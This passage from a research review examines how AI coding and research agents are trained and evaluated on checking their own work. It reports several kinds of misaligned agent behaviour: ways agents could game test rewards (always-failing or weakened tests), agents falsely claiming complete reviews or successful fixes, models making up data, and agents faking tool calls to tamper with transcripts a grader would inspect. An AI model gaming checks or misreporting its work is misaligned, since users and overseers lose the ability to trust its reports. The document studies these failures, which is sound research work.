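Suppose a test fails the old code, passes the reference repair, accepts all four other correct repairs, and rejects three of four wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is (100% + 75%) / 2 = 87.5%, so it earns a reward of 0.5. Suppose another test requires a detail of the reference repair, such as the wording of an error message. If it rejects three of the four other correct repairs and all four wrong ones, its balanced accuracy is (25% + 100%) / 2 = 62.5%, so it earns 0.2. The reward therefore discourages tests that fit only the reference repair, though they can still earn more than zero.

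After training, 62.2% of tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference repair, up from 22.2% before. The benefit to repairs depended on who had written the tests. Each figure below is the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the tests | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
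| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The original test agent's feedback was worse than no feedback. When a test expects the wrong behaviour, a correct repair fails it, and the repair agent may then break the repair to pass the test. An instruction to always test would therefore have made repairs worse until someone improved the tests.

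Together, the two trained agents solved 72.6% of the issues, 11.4 percentage points more than the original repair agent alone. But 7.1 of those points came from training the repair agent and appeared even without tests. The other 4.3 came from the trained test agent's feedback, which required extra computation to write tests and revise repairs. Tao and colleagues did not compare this with using the same computation for something else.

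A single focused test may also not be enough for larger tasks. GPT-5.6's own tests raised its solve rate from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Feedback from the official tests raised the Pro rate to 73.4%, so the model was able to use better feedback. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro's issues require more kinds of behaviour than one set of tests covered. The median Pro issue has three official tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it, while the median Verified issue has one.

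The test agent was trained only on Python. Its tests met the same standard on 66.7% of issues in Rust and 58.3% in C++, but only 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java. This suggests that writing a good test depends on knowing a language's testing tools as well as understanding the bug.

### How an agent could game these rewards

A faulty variant often crashes, and a crash makes almost any test fail. If crashes counted as detections, an agent could earn reward for a test without assertions, or for a test that is itself broken. Mohsin and colleagues count only failed assertions as detections. When they also counted uncaught errors, the share of accepted repairs that were correct fell from 41.7% to 33.0%, and the solve rate fell from 43.0% to 39.6%. ExecCritic instead excludes an attempt from training if any run on another repair breaks for technical reasons.

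The rule about assertions has a small drawback. In the shop example, the bug is a crash, so a test that only calls the function with an empty list would earn no reward for detecting a variant that still divides by zero. The agent would have to write a test that catches the error and turns it into a failed assertion.

Padding a test with copies of a good assertion doesn't help under Mohsin's rule, because the copies share the credit. It also matters which assertions get the credit. When the researchers gave every assertion the same credit, 38.0% of accepted repairs were right, and when they shuffled the credit at random, 31.5% were. Long assertions still have an advantage. Every word receives its assertion's full share, so a long assertion gets more in total than a short one that catches the same faults. Mohsin and colleagues note that dividing by length would remove this advantage. Zhu and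 colleagues face a similar problem because they give a bonus for specific and varied assertions. They cap the bonus so that a model can't keep raising it by adding more assertions.

An agent can also learn to catch the particular faults used in its training. Mohsin and colleagues checked for this by changing which model wrote the faulty variants. They then ran each test unchanged on a fresh set.

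| Model that wrote variants for training | Training issues where the test caught every variant | Fresh variants caught |
|---|---|---|
| None, fixed rules only | 100% | 66% |
| An untuned model of the same size | 99% | 71% |
| A model from the agent's own family | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 85% |

The agent that did best in training did worst on new faults. A developer who looked only at the training figures would have chosen the fixed rules, which are also the easiest way to produce variants.

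Even with the strongest source, detection fell as the errors became less like those in training. The fully trained agent's tests rejected 91% of variants made with familiar rules, 84% of those made with unfamiliar rules, and 79% of those made by a model that had played no part in training. They rejected 74% of natural errors (wrong repairs by other systems), up from 62% before reinforcement learning. This 12-point gain was about as large as the gain on variants made with familiar rules. But the tests still accepted about a quarter of the wrong repairs by other systems, which most resemble what the tests would be used to check in practice.

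A test that always fails catches every wrong repair, but it also rejects every right one. ExecCritic gives such a test no reward, because a test must pass the reference repair to earn any. Code-A1 discards tests that it can't make agree with a correct solution. Mohsin's main defence is a penalty for rejecting the agent's own repair when that repair is right. The researchers say this prevents an always-failing test from looking useful, but by their published formula, such a test would still get a *check* score of 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 when the agent's repair is right. A test that accepts right repairs and catches eight of ten wrong ones scores only 0.8.

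The agent apparently did not discover this, since its tests accepted 80% of correct repairs after reinforcement learning, up from 72% before. This may be partly because the agent sees when its test fails on its own repair and is likely to respond by changing one of them. Relying on that seems risky with a more capable agent or longer training. Mohsin and colleagues also tried a version that takes credit away from assertions that reject correct repairs. With this change, the tests accepted 84% of alternative correct repairs, up from 78%, and rejected wrong ones about as often, so it looks like an improvement with little downside.

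**Weakening the test.** ExecCritic freezes the test, so the repair agent can't delete an assertion that its repair fails. During training, any forbidden change to the tests gives the agent zero reward. Tao and colleagues did not test the effect of removing this protection. Mohsin's agent may revise its test, so the main deterrent to weakening it is the reward, since a weaker test usually catches fewer wrong repairs and earns less.

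A repair agent can also rely too much on feedback by submitting a half-finished repair and using the test to find out what is missing. Tao and colleagues give a correct repair a reward of 1.5 if the first version was correct and 1.0 if it needed revision. Without the extra 0.5, the trained agent's first repairs solved 66.4% of issues instead of 68.3%, and its final repairs solved 71.4% instead of 72.6%.

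### What zero surviving mutants proves

When a test catches every mutant, it is tempting to conclude that the test misses almost nothing. The strength of that conclusion depends on how many mutants there were. Suppose a share ρ of all mutants of a certain kind would get past the test. The chance that it catches *M* of them in a row is (1 − ρ)^*M*. If this chance is below 5%, the result would be surprising, so with 95% confidence

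ρ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*M*)

| Mutants, all caught | Share that could still get past the test |
|---|---|
| 8 | up to 31% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 32 | up to 8.9% |
| 64 | up to 4.6% |
| 300 | up to 1.0% |

A test that catches ten out of ten mutants could therefore still miss a quarter of such mutants. Mohsin and colleagues draw eight variants for each repair during training, so a test that catches all eight could still miss up to 31%.

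The formula also requires the researcher to freeze the test first and then draw the variants independently from one unchanging source. The variants used in training don't meet this condition, because the agent sees the ones its test missed and revises the test until it catches them. Mohsin and colleagues therefore checked frozen tests on 32 or 64 new variants.

Even then, the bound covers only mutants from that source. It doesn't limit how many natural errors the test would miss, and the fall from 91% to 74% shows that the difference can be large. The bound also doesn't show that the test accepts correct code, since a test that always fails leaves no surviving mutants either.

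### The need for correct answers during training

All of these methods depend on somebody already knowing what correct work looks like.

| Method | What it needs during training |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' CURE | Trusted tests for each exercise |
| Wang and colleagues' Code-A1 | A correct solution |
| MIST-RL and Ockhamareto | Correct code to mutate |
| Mohsin and colleagues' method | Official tests for each issue |
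| ExecCritic | A reference repair, and other repairs already judged right or wrong |

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that CURE uses trusted tests to label programs. It therefore still depends on reference answers, even though its developers emphasise that it needs no correct programs.

The training is worthwhile because the trained agents don't need these answers when they work for a user. But developers need the answers during training, which limits where they can train. Software projects have millions of old bugs with known fixes, while a request for a market analysis or a new experiment usually has no known answer. Developers can't yet show with these methods that the skill would carry over to such work.

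The answers used to score a test also have to be right. If the official tests are too strict, as many of those Zhang and colleagues audited were, a good test loses reward for accepting a correct repair.

A trained tester can reduce the need for new trusted answers. Wang and colleagues trained a model with CURE, then used the tests it wrote as the only reward for training another model. The improvement was similar to that from trusted tests, but the tester's own training had used trusted answers, and the exercises were short. In the harder setting of ExecCritic, the repair agent's final solve rate was 70.9% when it trained with feedback from generated tests, compared with 72.6% with official tests, even though an official evaluation still decided the largest rewards in training.

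These methods also improve an agent's ability to check its claims far more directly than its tendency to do so. Mohsin's training asks for a test in every attempt, and ExecCritic's test agent only writes tests. Neither experiment shows whether an agent would write such a test when tests are optional.

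## Can checking be taught by example, and does it carry over to new tasks?

Developers can train a model on examples of good checks instead of rewarding it for making them. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a student model on recorded trajectories, making it more likely to take the recorded steps in the same situations. Researchers call this *distillation* when the recordings come from a stronger model, the teacher.

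The student will later face situations that the recordings don't cover. Suppose a strong teacher repairs the shop's averaging function. It remembers to handle the empty list from the start, so its checks find only a small rounding error. A student that copies the whole recording sees how to find a rounding error in a nearly finished repair. When it works alone and forgets the empty list, it has seen no example of how to discover that mistake.

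### Letting the teacher take over

Luo and colleagues therefore have the teacher check the student's own work. Their method, *student-conditioned verification distillation*, works as follows:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over in the same session, with the same files and history. A temporary instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again.
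3. The researchers keep the trajectory only if the final work passes the task's official tests.
4. They delete the temporary instruction from the record.
5. They train the student on the teacher's steps alone. The student's steps stay visible as context, but training doesn't reinforce them.

In the shop example, the student would add the line that converts text to numbers. The teacher would then print the summary for a day without sales, see the crash and fix it, and the student would learn to take those steps after making that mistake. Candidates that are already right are also useful, because they provide examples of the teacher checking the work and then stopping.

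Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models in this way, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher and about 7,500 examples for each model. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same models on GLM-5.2's whole trajectories for the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Whole trajectories | Teacher takes over |
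|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

On TerminalBench, models trained with the takeover method scored 9.7 to 16.9 points higher than the untrained models and 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than models trained to copy whole trajectories. All the training tasks were terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified tests whether the training helps or harms other work. Copying whole trajectories lowered scores there by 6 to 26 points, while the effect of the takeover method ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 4.3.

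The harm from full imitation has more than one possible cause. SWE-bench also used a different scaffold, OpenHands, and a student trained to copy everything GLM-5.2 did in Terminus-2 may have lost behaviors that worked well in OpenHands. The takeover method trains on only part of each trajectory, so it may change the student less.

### Where the gain comes from

Luo and colleagues tested whether the source of the mistakes matters by training Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of examples for the same tasks. The candidates came from different models, but GLM-5.2 always did the checking and repairing, and Qwen3.5-9B learned only from that part.

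| Source of the candidates | Tasks solved by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.2% |

The order fits the theory, but the top and bottom rows differ by fewer than four of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and scores for the middle two rows varied by four or five points between runs. The student's own mistakes are probably the best teaching material, but this test alone is weak evidence for that.

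The trained models scored an average of 12.7 points higher than the untrained ones. Better first candidates account for 5.5 of these points, and later steps account for the other 7.2. The improvement in first candidates is surprising because the training covered only the steps after a first candidate. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may influence earlier decisions. The student may also have learned from the good code in the teacher's repairs.

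By the same split of the published figures, full imitation improved first candidates by about 1.4 points and the later stage by 4.2. So more than half of the takeover method's lead over full imitation comes from better first candidates, even though the method is meant to teach checking and repair.

On tasks that all versions of a model could solve, the trained students took 12% to 36% fewer turns than the untrained models and made slightly fewer tool calls, but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. They may have chosen their checks more carefully, or just thought longer about everything.

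### What a good example contains

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better teacher. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected successful trajectories from four teachers on the same 8,100 tasks and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set. They also measured how often each teacher looked at the relevant file or folder before acting on it. The scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

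| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Actions preceded by a relevant look | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 20.6% |

The weakest of the four teachers inspected files most often and produced the best student. The teachers also differ in many other ways, so Yang and colleagues varied how much inspection the students learned. Using DeepSeek's trajectories, they left some inspection steps visible but stopped training the student to produce them. Doing this for inspections of relevant files lowered the student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while doing it for the same number of inspections of irrelevant files lowered it only to 19.7%. They also told Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect files thoroughly before changing anything, and training on its new trajectories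 raised the student's score from 15.4% to 19.5%.

Yang and colleagues compared students trained on DeepSeek's longest and shortest successful attempts at the same hard tasks. The longest attempts contained more errors and recoveries, but the student trained on them was slightly worse. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' results, because DeepSeek was recovering from its own errors rather than the student's.

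Most of this evidence concerns inspecting things before acting, which is different from testing a finished claim. An agent can read a function carefully before editing it and still never run the edited version on an empty list.

### Learning to judge answers

A model can also learn from its own answers without a teacher. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen models answered mathematics problems and then judged whether each answer was right. A program compared the answers with a key, and the model earned a reward only for a correct verdict. Half of the answers in each batch were right, so a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. Other copies trained in the usual way, with a reward for solving the problems.

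The table shows the share of problems solved across six benchmarks, the average answer length, and the share of correct verdicts on another model's solutions.

| Model | Rewarded for | Problems solved | Tokens per answer | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
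| Qwen2.5-3B | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models rewarded only for judging answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote much shorter answers. Alternating between the two rewards worked best, and the three models then solved 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% of problems. Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge answers. That holds for the two smaller models, but the 7B model judged almost as well after training to solve as after training to judge.

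Chen and colleagues' results don't show that a model trained to judge answers would write better tests, because their models had no tools and the problems had short, definite answers. A model giving a verdict in text only has to decide whether an answer looks right, and it relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer. To build an executable check, an agent has to choose an input that could expose an error, find the right result for that input and write code that runs. Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, chose good inputs for tests of Python functions but often worked out the wrong expected values. Another person can also rerun an executable check, unlike a verdict.

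### When a claim can't be run

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent how business went in June. The agent reports that average daily sales rose by 12% because the shop opened earlier. It can recalculate the 12% from the till records, but it can't run a command to verify that opening earlier caused the rise.

In research, the closest thing to running a test is often reproducing the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, mostly in AI. Code was released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were released for only 38%. A seed fixes the random choices a program makes. Without it, a second run may give a different number, and the reader can't easily tell whether chance or an error caused the difference. The sample is small, but these figures are more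 reliable than most in the survey, because its raters agreed more often about released materials than about matters such as a system's autonomy.

An exact reproduction confirms that the code produces the reported number, but it doesn't reveal a weak comparison or a result picked from many attempts. If the agent in the shop tries twenty ways of grouping the days and reports the one in which opening hours seem to matter, a rerun will reproduce that result every time. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) describes a remedy in which the agent commits to its analysis before it sees each new batch of data. The agent in the shop would choose one grouping and then apply it to July's data.

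Some fields have better outside checks than others. A proof assistant can check a theorem, and a laboratory can measure whether a new material has the predicted property. In other fields, the main check may be another model's opinion. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when grading its own work.

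### Training agents to support claims in data analysis

Data analysis is similar to software in that a program can recalculate most of the numbers. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to connect every claim in its answer to evidence. To state a number, the agent must link the sentence to a value its code has computed, and the software rejects the sentence if no such value exists. To draw a conclusion, the agent must list the earlier claims it rests on. A reader can then trace any conclusion back to the raw data.

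The model first imitated about 36,000 examples made with a stronger teacher. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for code that ran, conclusions that followed from the listed claims, and good final answers. The last column shows the share of claims that a judge model could recover from the evidence the agent left.

| Training | Score on four benchmarks | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| None, in an ordinary scaffold | 62.4 | 59.5% |
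| Imitation only | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| Imitation, then a reward for the answer alone | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards for answer and evidence | 73.7 | 87.6% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, and an outcome reward then undid part of it. Prompting an untrained model to record its evidence also helped, but less than training. A model can support its claims well without answering the question. When Jin and colleagues left complete trajectories out of the imitation stage, the share of supported claims rose to 95.0%, but the benchmark score fell to 37.8.

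A claim with support can still be false. If the agent in the shop counts refunds as sales, its 12% will be wrong even though it traces back to the till records. Jin and colleagues note that the software confirms only where a value came from, not whether the sentence describes it correctly. But a person who wants to check the 12% at least knows which calculation to read.

*ClawLoop* (2026) describes training examples with a more demanding kind of check. Its agent learns from its own successful attempts, mainly on tasks that it solves only some of the time, because it has to check its work on those. In one attempt, the agent recalculated total revenue by a separate route and confirmed the reported figure. It then checked the order of its results, and that check failed. The agent found that the check had wrongly rejected categories with equal values, and it kept its correct answer. An example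 like this can teach a model to question failed checks as well as passed ones.

### Training agents to check facts

Checking a factual claim usually means looking something up. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, break an answer into at most three small questions, such as whether a certain source contains a certain figure. On web research tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, this method rejected 71% of wrong answers, but a quarter of the answers it rejected were right. When the checker tried to verify the whole answer at once, it caught 48% of wrong answers, because it tended to solve the task again and repeat the original mistakes. A checker that looked nothing up caught 14%.

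Wan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 4,646 examples from such checks, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, ten rounds of checking and revision raised this model's score by 5.5 points. A model trained without the checking examples gained 2.6 points. The difference is about five of GAIA's 165 questions.

Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Marco DeepResearch*, report a similarly modest effect. They used a team of models to produce trajectories in which a separate verifier checks each intermediate answer and the final one, then rewrote these as the work of a single agent. Adding them to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter web research agent raised its average score across four benchmarks by 2.0 points, with most of the gain on GAIA. The agent also had more examples to learn from, so the checks may not explain the whole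 gain.

A research agent can reach the right answer even after a useless check. *Argus* (2026) addresses this problem in its reward by having the agent write one answer from the evidence it had before checking and another from the evidence it had afterwards. Comparing the two answers shows whether the check contributed anything.

Checking can also make answers worse. In *Vestrum* (2026), which studies scaffolds rather than training, an audit of the claims in an agent's answers changed 17 answers, improving none and making three worse. The developers moved the check to an earlier stage, where it compares the agent's notes with their sources and never changes the answer directly.

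### New projects, new kinds of task and no reminder

Training could carry over to new software projects, to new kinds of task, or from checking on request to checking unprompted.

The evidence is strongest for carryover to new projects. Mohsin and colleagues' reward-based training helped about as much on projects excluded from training as on the others. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) also reports gains on three unfamiliar benchmarks, with the highest scores on the one most like the training data.

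Evidence on whether checking carries over to new kinds of task is mixed. After Luo and colleagues trained three models on terminal tasks, two became slightly better at fixing bugs and one became slightly worse. Terminal tasks and bug fixing are both software work, and the scores measure solved issues rather than the quality of the checks.

The ability to judge work may carry over more widely. *TrajAD* (2026) trained a model to find errors in agents' trajectories from mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks. The trained model then did better than an untrained one on tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated world. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that a model trained to use tools over many steps judged full reasoning better than models trained on other single subjects.

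Specific checks seem to need more adjustment. *CLIFT* (2026) moved a set of checking questions for web agents to a benchmark of live websites. This required rewriting some questions, adding others and recalibrating the set on graded attempts from the new benchmark. After that, 100 of the 132 questions were reliable enough to use. None of these experiments taught an agent to write software tests and then measured how well it checked a data analysis or a factual report.

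There is almost no evidence that training turns checking on request into an unprompted habit. Luo and colleagues' method is well suited to teaching this habit, because the teacher checks under an instruction that the student never sees. But their students already checked more than 99% of their candidates before training, so training could barely raise that rate. Two other studies don't test unprompted checking, because VeriGraph's software requires the agent to link its claims to evidence, and a separate module starts every check in Wan and colleagues' experiment.

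A better test would start with a model that seldom checks its work. GPT-5.2 might be one, if it turns out to run one-line checks as rarely as it writes test files. The researcher would train one copy on trajectories in which a teacher follows a hidden instruction to check its claims, and another on trajectories for the same tasks without the checks. Both copies would then work on unfamiliar tasks in a scaffold that never mentions testing, and the researcher would count how many of its claims each copy checked before reporting them.

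## Do agents' own checks make their work easier for people to oversee?

Even a poor check can help a person oversee an agent's work if the person sees the check as well as its result. The agent in the shop told the owner that the crash was gone and that its test passed. If the owner reads only this message, they have little reason to doubt it. But the test is one short line with the prices 2, 4 and 6, and reading it may lead the owner to ask what happens on a day without sales.

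Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, propose measuring the *verifiability* of an agent's work by how well people's judgements of whether it is correct match the truth on average. By this measure, a check helps if people who see it accept more correct work or reject more incorrect work, without getting worse at the other.

### What a check offers a reader

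A person who reruns a check doesn't have to trust the agent's account of it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents on public projects. In one session, an agent reported a change meant to fix a display error. The user rebuilt the program, tried it on a new case and replied that the display was still broken. This test refuted the agent's claim and gave it a failing case. But the user had to work out how to test the fix, which the agent could have made easier by supplying a command.

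A test can also be much shorter than the change it covers. Wang and colleagues show that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the reference repairs. Sion and April argue that because people can't read code as fast as agents write it, people should review the evidence about the code instead. The verification contract they propose grows with the number of requirements and risks, and a person can still read it when the program is too long to review.

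People who read an agent's test may know things that the agent doesn't. The shop's owner knows that some days have no sales and others have only refunds, and can look for these cases in a test without understanding the repair. Another test from the same agent wouldn't add this knowledge.

Developers already ask agents for this kind of evidence. In earlier research that Yang and colleagues review, developers asked agents to run the code, show their changes and explain where they had made them. In interviews, developers said they oversaw finished work by looking at its outputs, the agent's reasons and summaries of the changes. These studies show what developers look at, but not whether looking at it makes their judgements more accurate.

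### How a passing check can mislead

Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the agent usually writes the tests along with the code. People then have to check that the tests capture the request and that the code is right, which Wang and colleagues call "a lateral shift, not reduction, in cognitive load". They still see value in tests that state a requirement once and save people from checking it repeatedly. The tests can also add a lot of reading. In Chen and colleagues' study, in the tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote any test files, it wrote three or four, which mostly printed values.

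A passing check can also lead people to trust a claim that it doesn't test. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the proposed change that the user was waiting for had not been updated. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a simple stand-in for the program it belonged to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, it hung.

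Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 56 of them, the agent had treated a real edit or check as proof of something else. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, describes a simpler case in which the agent OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but its code passed none of the three hidden tests.

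How much harm this does depends on how the reviewer reacts. Suppose 20 of 100 repairs are wrong, and a careful reviewer finds 14 of them and misses six. The agent then attaches a passing test to every repair. If the reviewer relaxes and finds only 10, ten wrong repairs get through. If the reviewer instead uses the tests to look for missing cases and finds 17, only three get through. Relaxing would often be a mistake, since an agent's last passing self-test can be very weak evidence that its work is right.

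None of these studies isolates the effect of an agent's own checks on how accurately people judge its work. Yang and colleagues mention one participant in an earlier study of AI-written code who relied on a comment describing behaviour that the code didn't have. Reassuring text can therefore mislead a programmer, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens or whether a test would have the same effect.

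An experiment could give reviewers the same right and wrong repairs in four versions:

- with no test
- with only a message that the tests passed
- with a readable test and the command to run it
- with an equally long test that has nothing to do with the bug

The irrelevant test would show whether reviewers respond to a test's content or merely to its presence. If reviewers normally accept 40% of wrong repairs and a readable test lowers this to 30%, the experiment would need about 360 independent verdicts on wrong repairs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

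Pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging, seem to be an easier source of evidence. Their records show how long the review took and what the maintainers decided. But simply comparing pull requests with and without tests wouldn't isolate the effect of the tests, because agents may add tests more often for some kinds of tasks, and some projects require them. Maintainers also merge some changes that turn out to be wrong, so a higher merge rate could mean either that tests help people recognise good work or that tests make people less careful.

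### When agents misreport their work

OverclaimBench, the benchmark used in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tests a basic part of truthful reporting by asking agents to review a set of files and explain how they scoped the review. In its five tasks, agents plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet mathematical proofs, audit a billing service, review the setup of cloud infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The files fit into every model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space.

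The researchers used each agent's tool calls to measure what it had read. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line that appeared nowhere else in the task's files. If an agent left any file unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether its final response and saved report falsely claimed a full review, failed to mention the gap, or admitted it. Eight of the twelve models ran in their developers' own scaffolds, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

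The last three columns of the table cover only the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Opened every file | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
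| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Fable 5 was the most likely to open every file, but when it didn't, it usually claimed that it had. Grok-4.6 rarely made that false claim and mostly said nothing about the files it had skipped. Gemini refused the three code reviews, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.

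The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each task.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, didn't mention the gap | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed them even more often. Admitting the gap didn't improve the review, but it let the user know that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

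These miss rates combine easy and hard tasks, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. Reading the relevant lines still clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all of those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

A main agent can start subagents and give each one part of a review. The researchers ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, both model families opened every file in more of their runs, although the gain for GPT-5.6-terra was not statistically significant. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model. This share was higher with subagents than without them for the Claude models, and stayed near 100% for the GPT models.

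Subagents didn't necessarily make any model less honest. They helped complete some reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete, and the reviews that were still incomplete may have been harder to describe accurately. A main agent may also not know what its subagents skipped. The paper quotes Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

The benchmark's rates are probably higher than those for everyday tasks. The researchers made the file collections large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have worsened the results for Claude models.

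### False claims in everyday work

Yang and colleagues also estimated how often real reports contain false or unsupported claims. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat and compared each with the record of the work before it. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and 100 of those reports had two or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. The developers had volunteered to share their sessions, so the rate in private company projects could differ.

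*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a much lower rate. In about 2% of 8,600 real sessions, agents severely misrepresented their success, for instance by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved the work. The rates probably differ mainly because Yang and colleagues also counted smaller errors. In one of their cases, an agent reported that a project's list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, although the agent had added only four, and the user noticed that the numbers looked wrong.

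In the disputed cases that Yang and colleagues could follow to the end, correcting such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (medians of three messages and 5.6 minutes). These times leave out most of the user's own work, because they exclude the gaps while the agent waited for the user. They often include finishing or repairing the agent's work as well as correcting its report.

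Some agents also invent evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI published six accounts of its models' misbehaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In some of these cases, models hid mistakes and made up data, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). A report can therefore contain a convincing table of results from an experiment the agent never ran.

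Copying a command's output into the report is only a partial remedy, because an agent may fake the output too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of the agents expected a grader to inspect their trajectories and tried ways to tamper with those trajectories. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A command that someone else can run is better evidence than pasted output, and a log is more trustworthy if the agent can't edit it.

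### When written reasoning reveals less

People and monitoring software can also read the reasoning that an agent writes as it works. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines *monitorability* as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning can be a large part of that evidence. In *Monitoring monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, monitors did better when they could read the agent's reasoning, and better still when they could also read its reasoning about follow-up questions.

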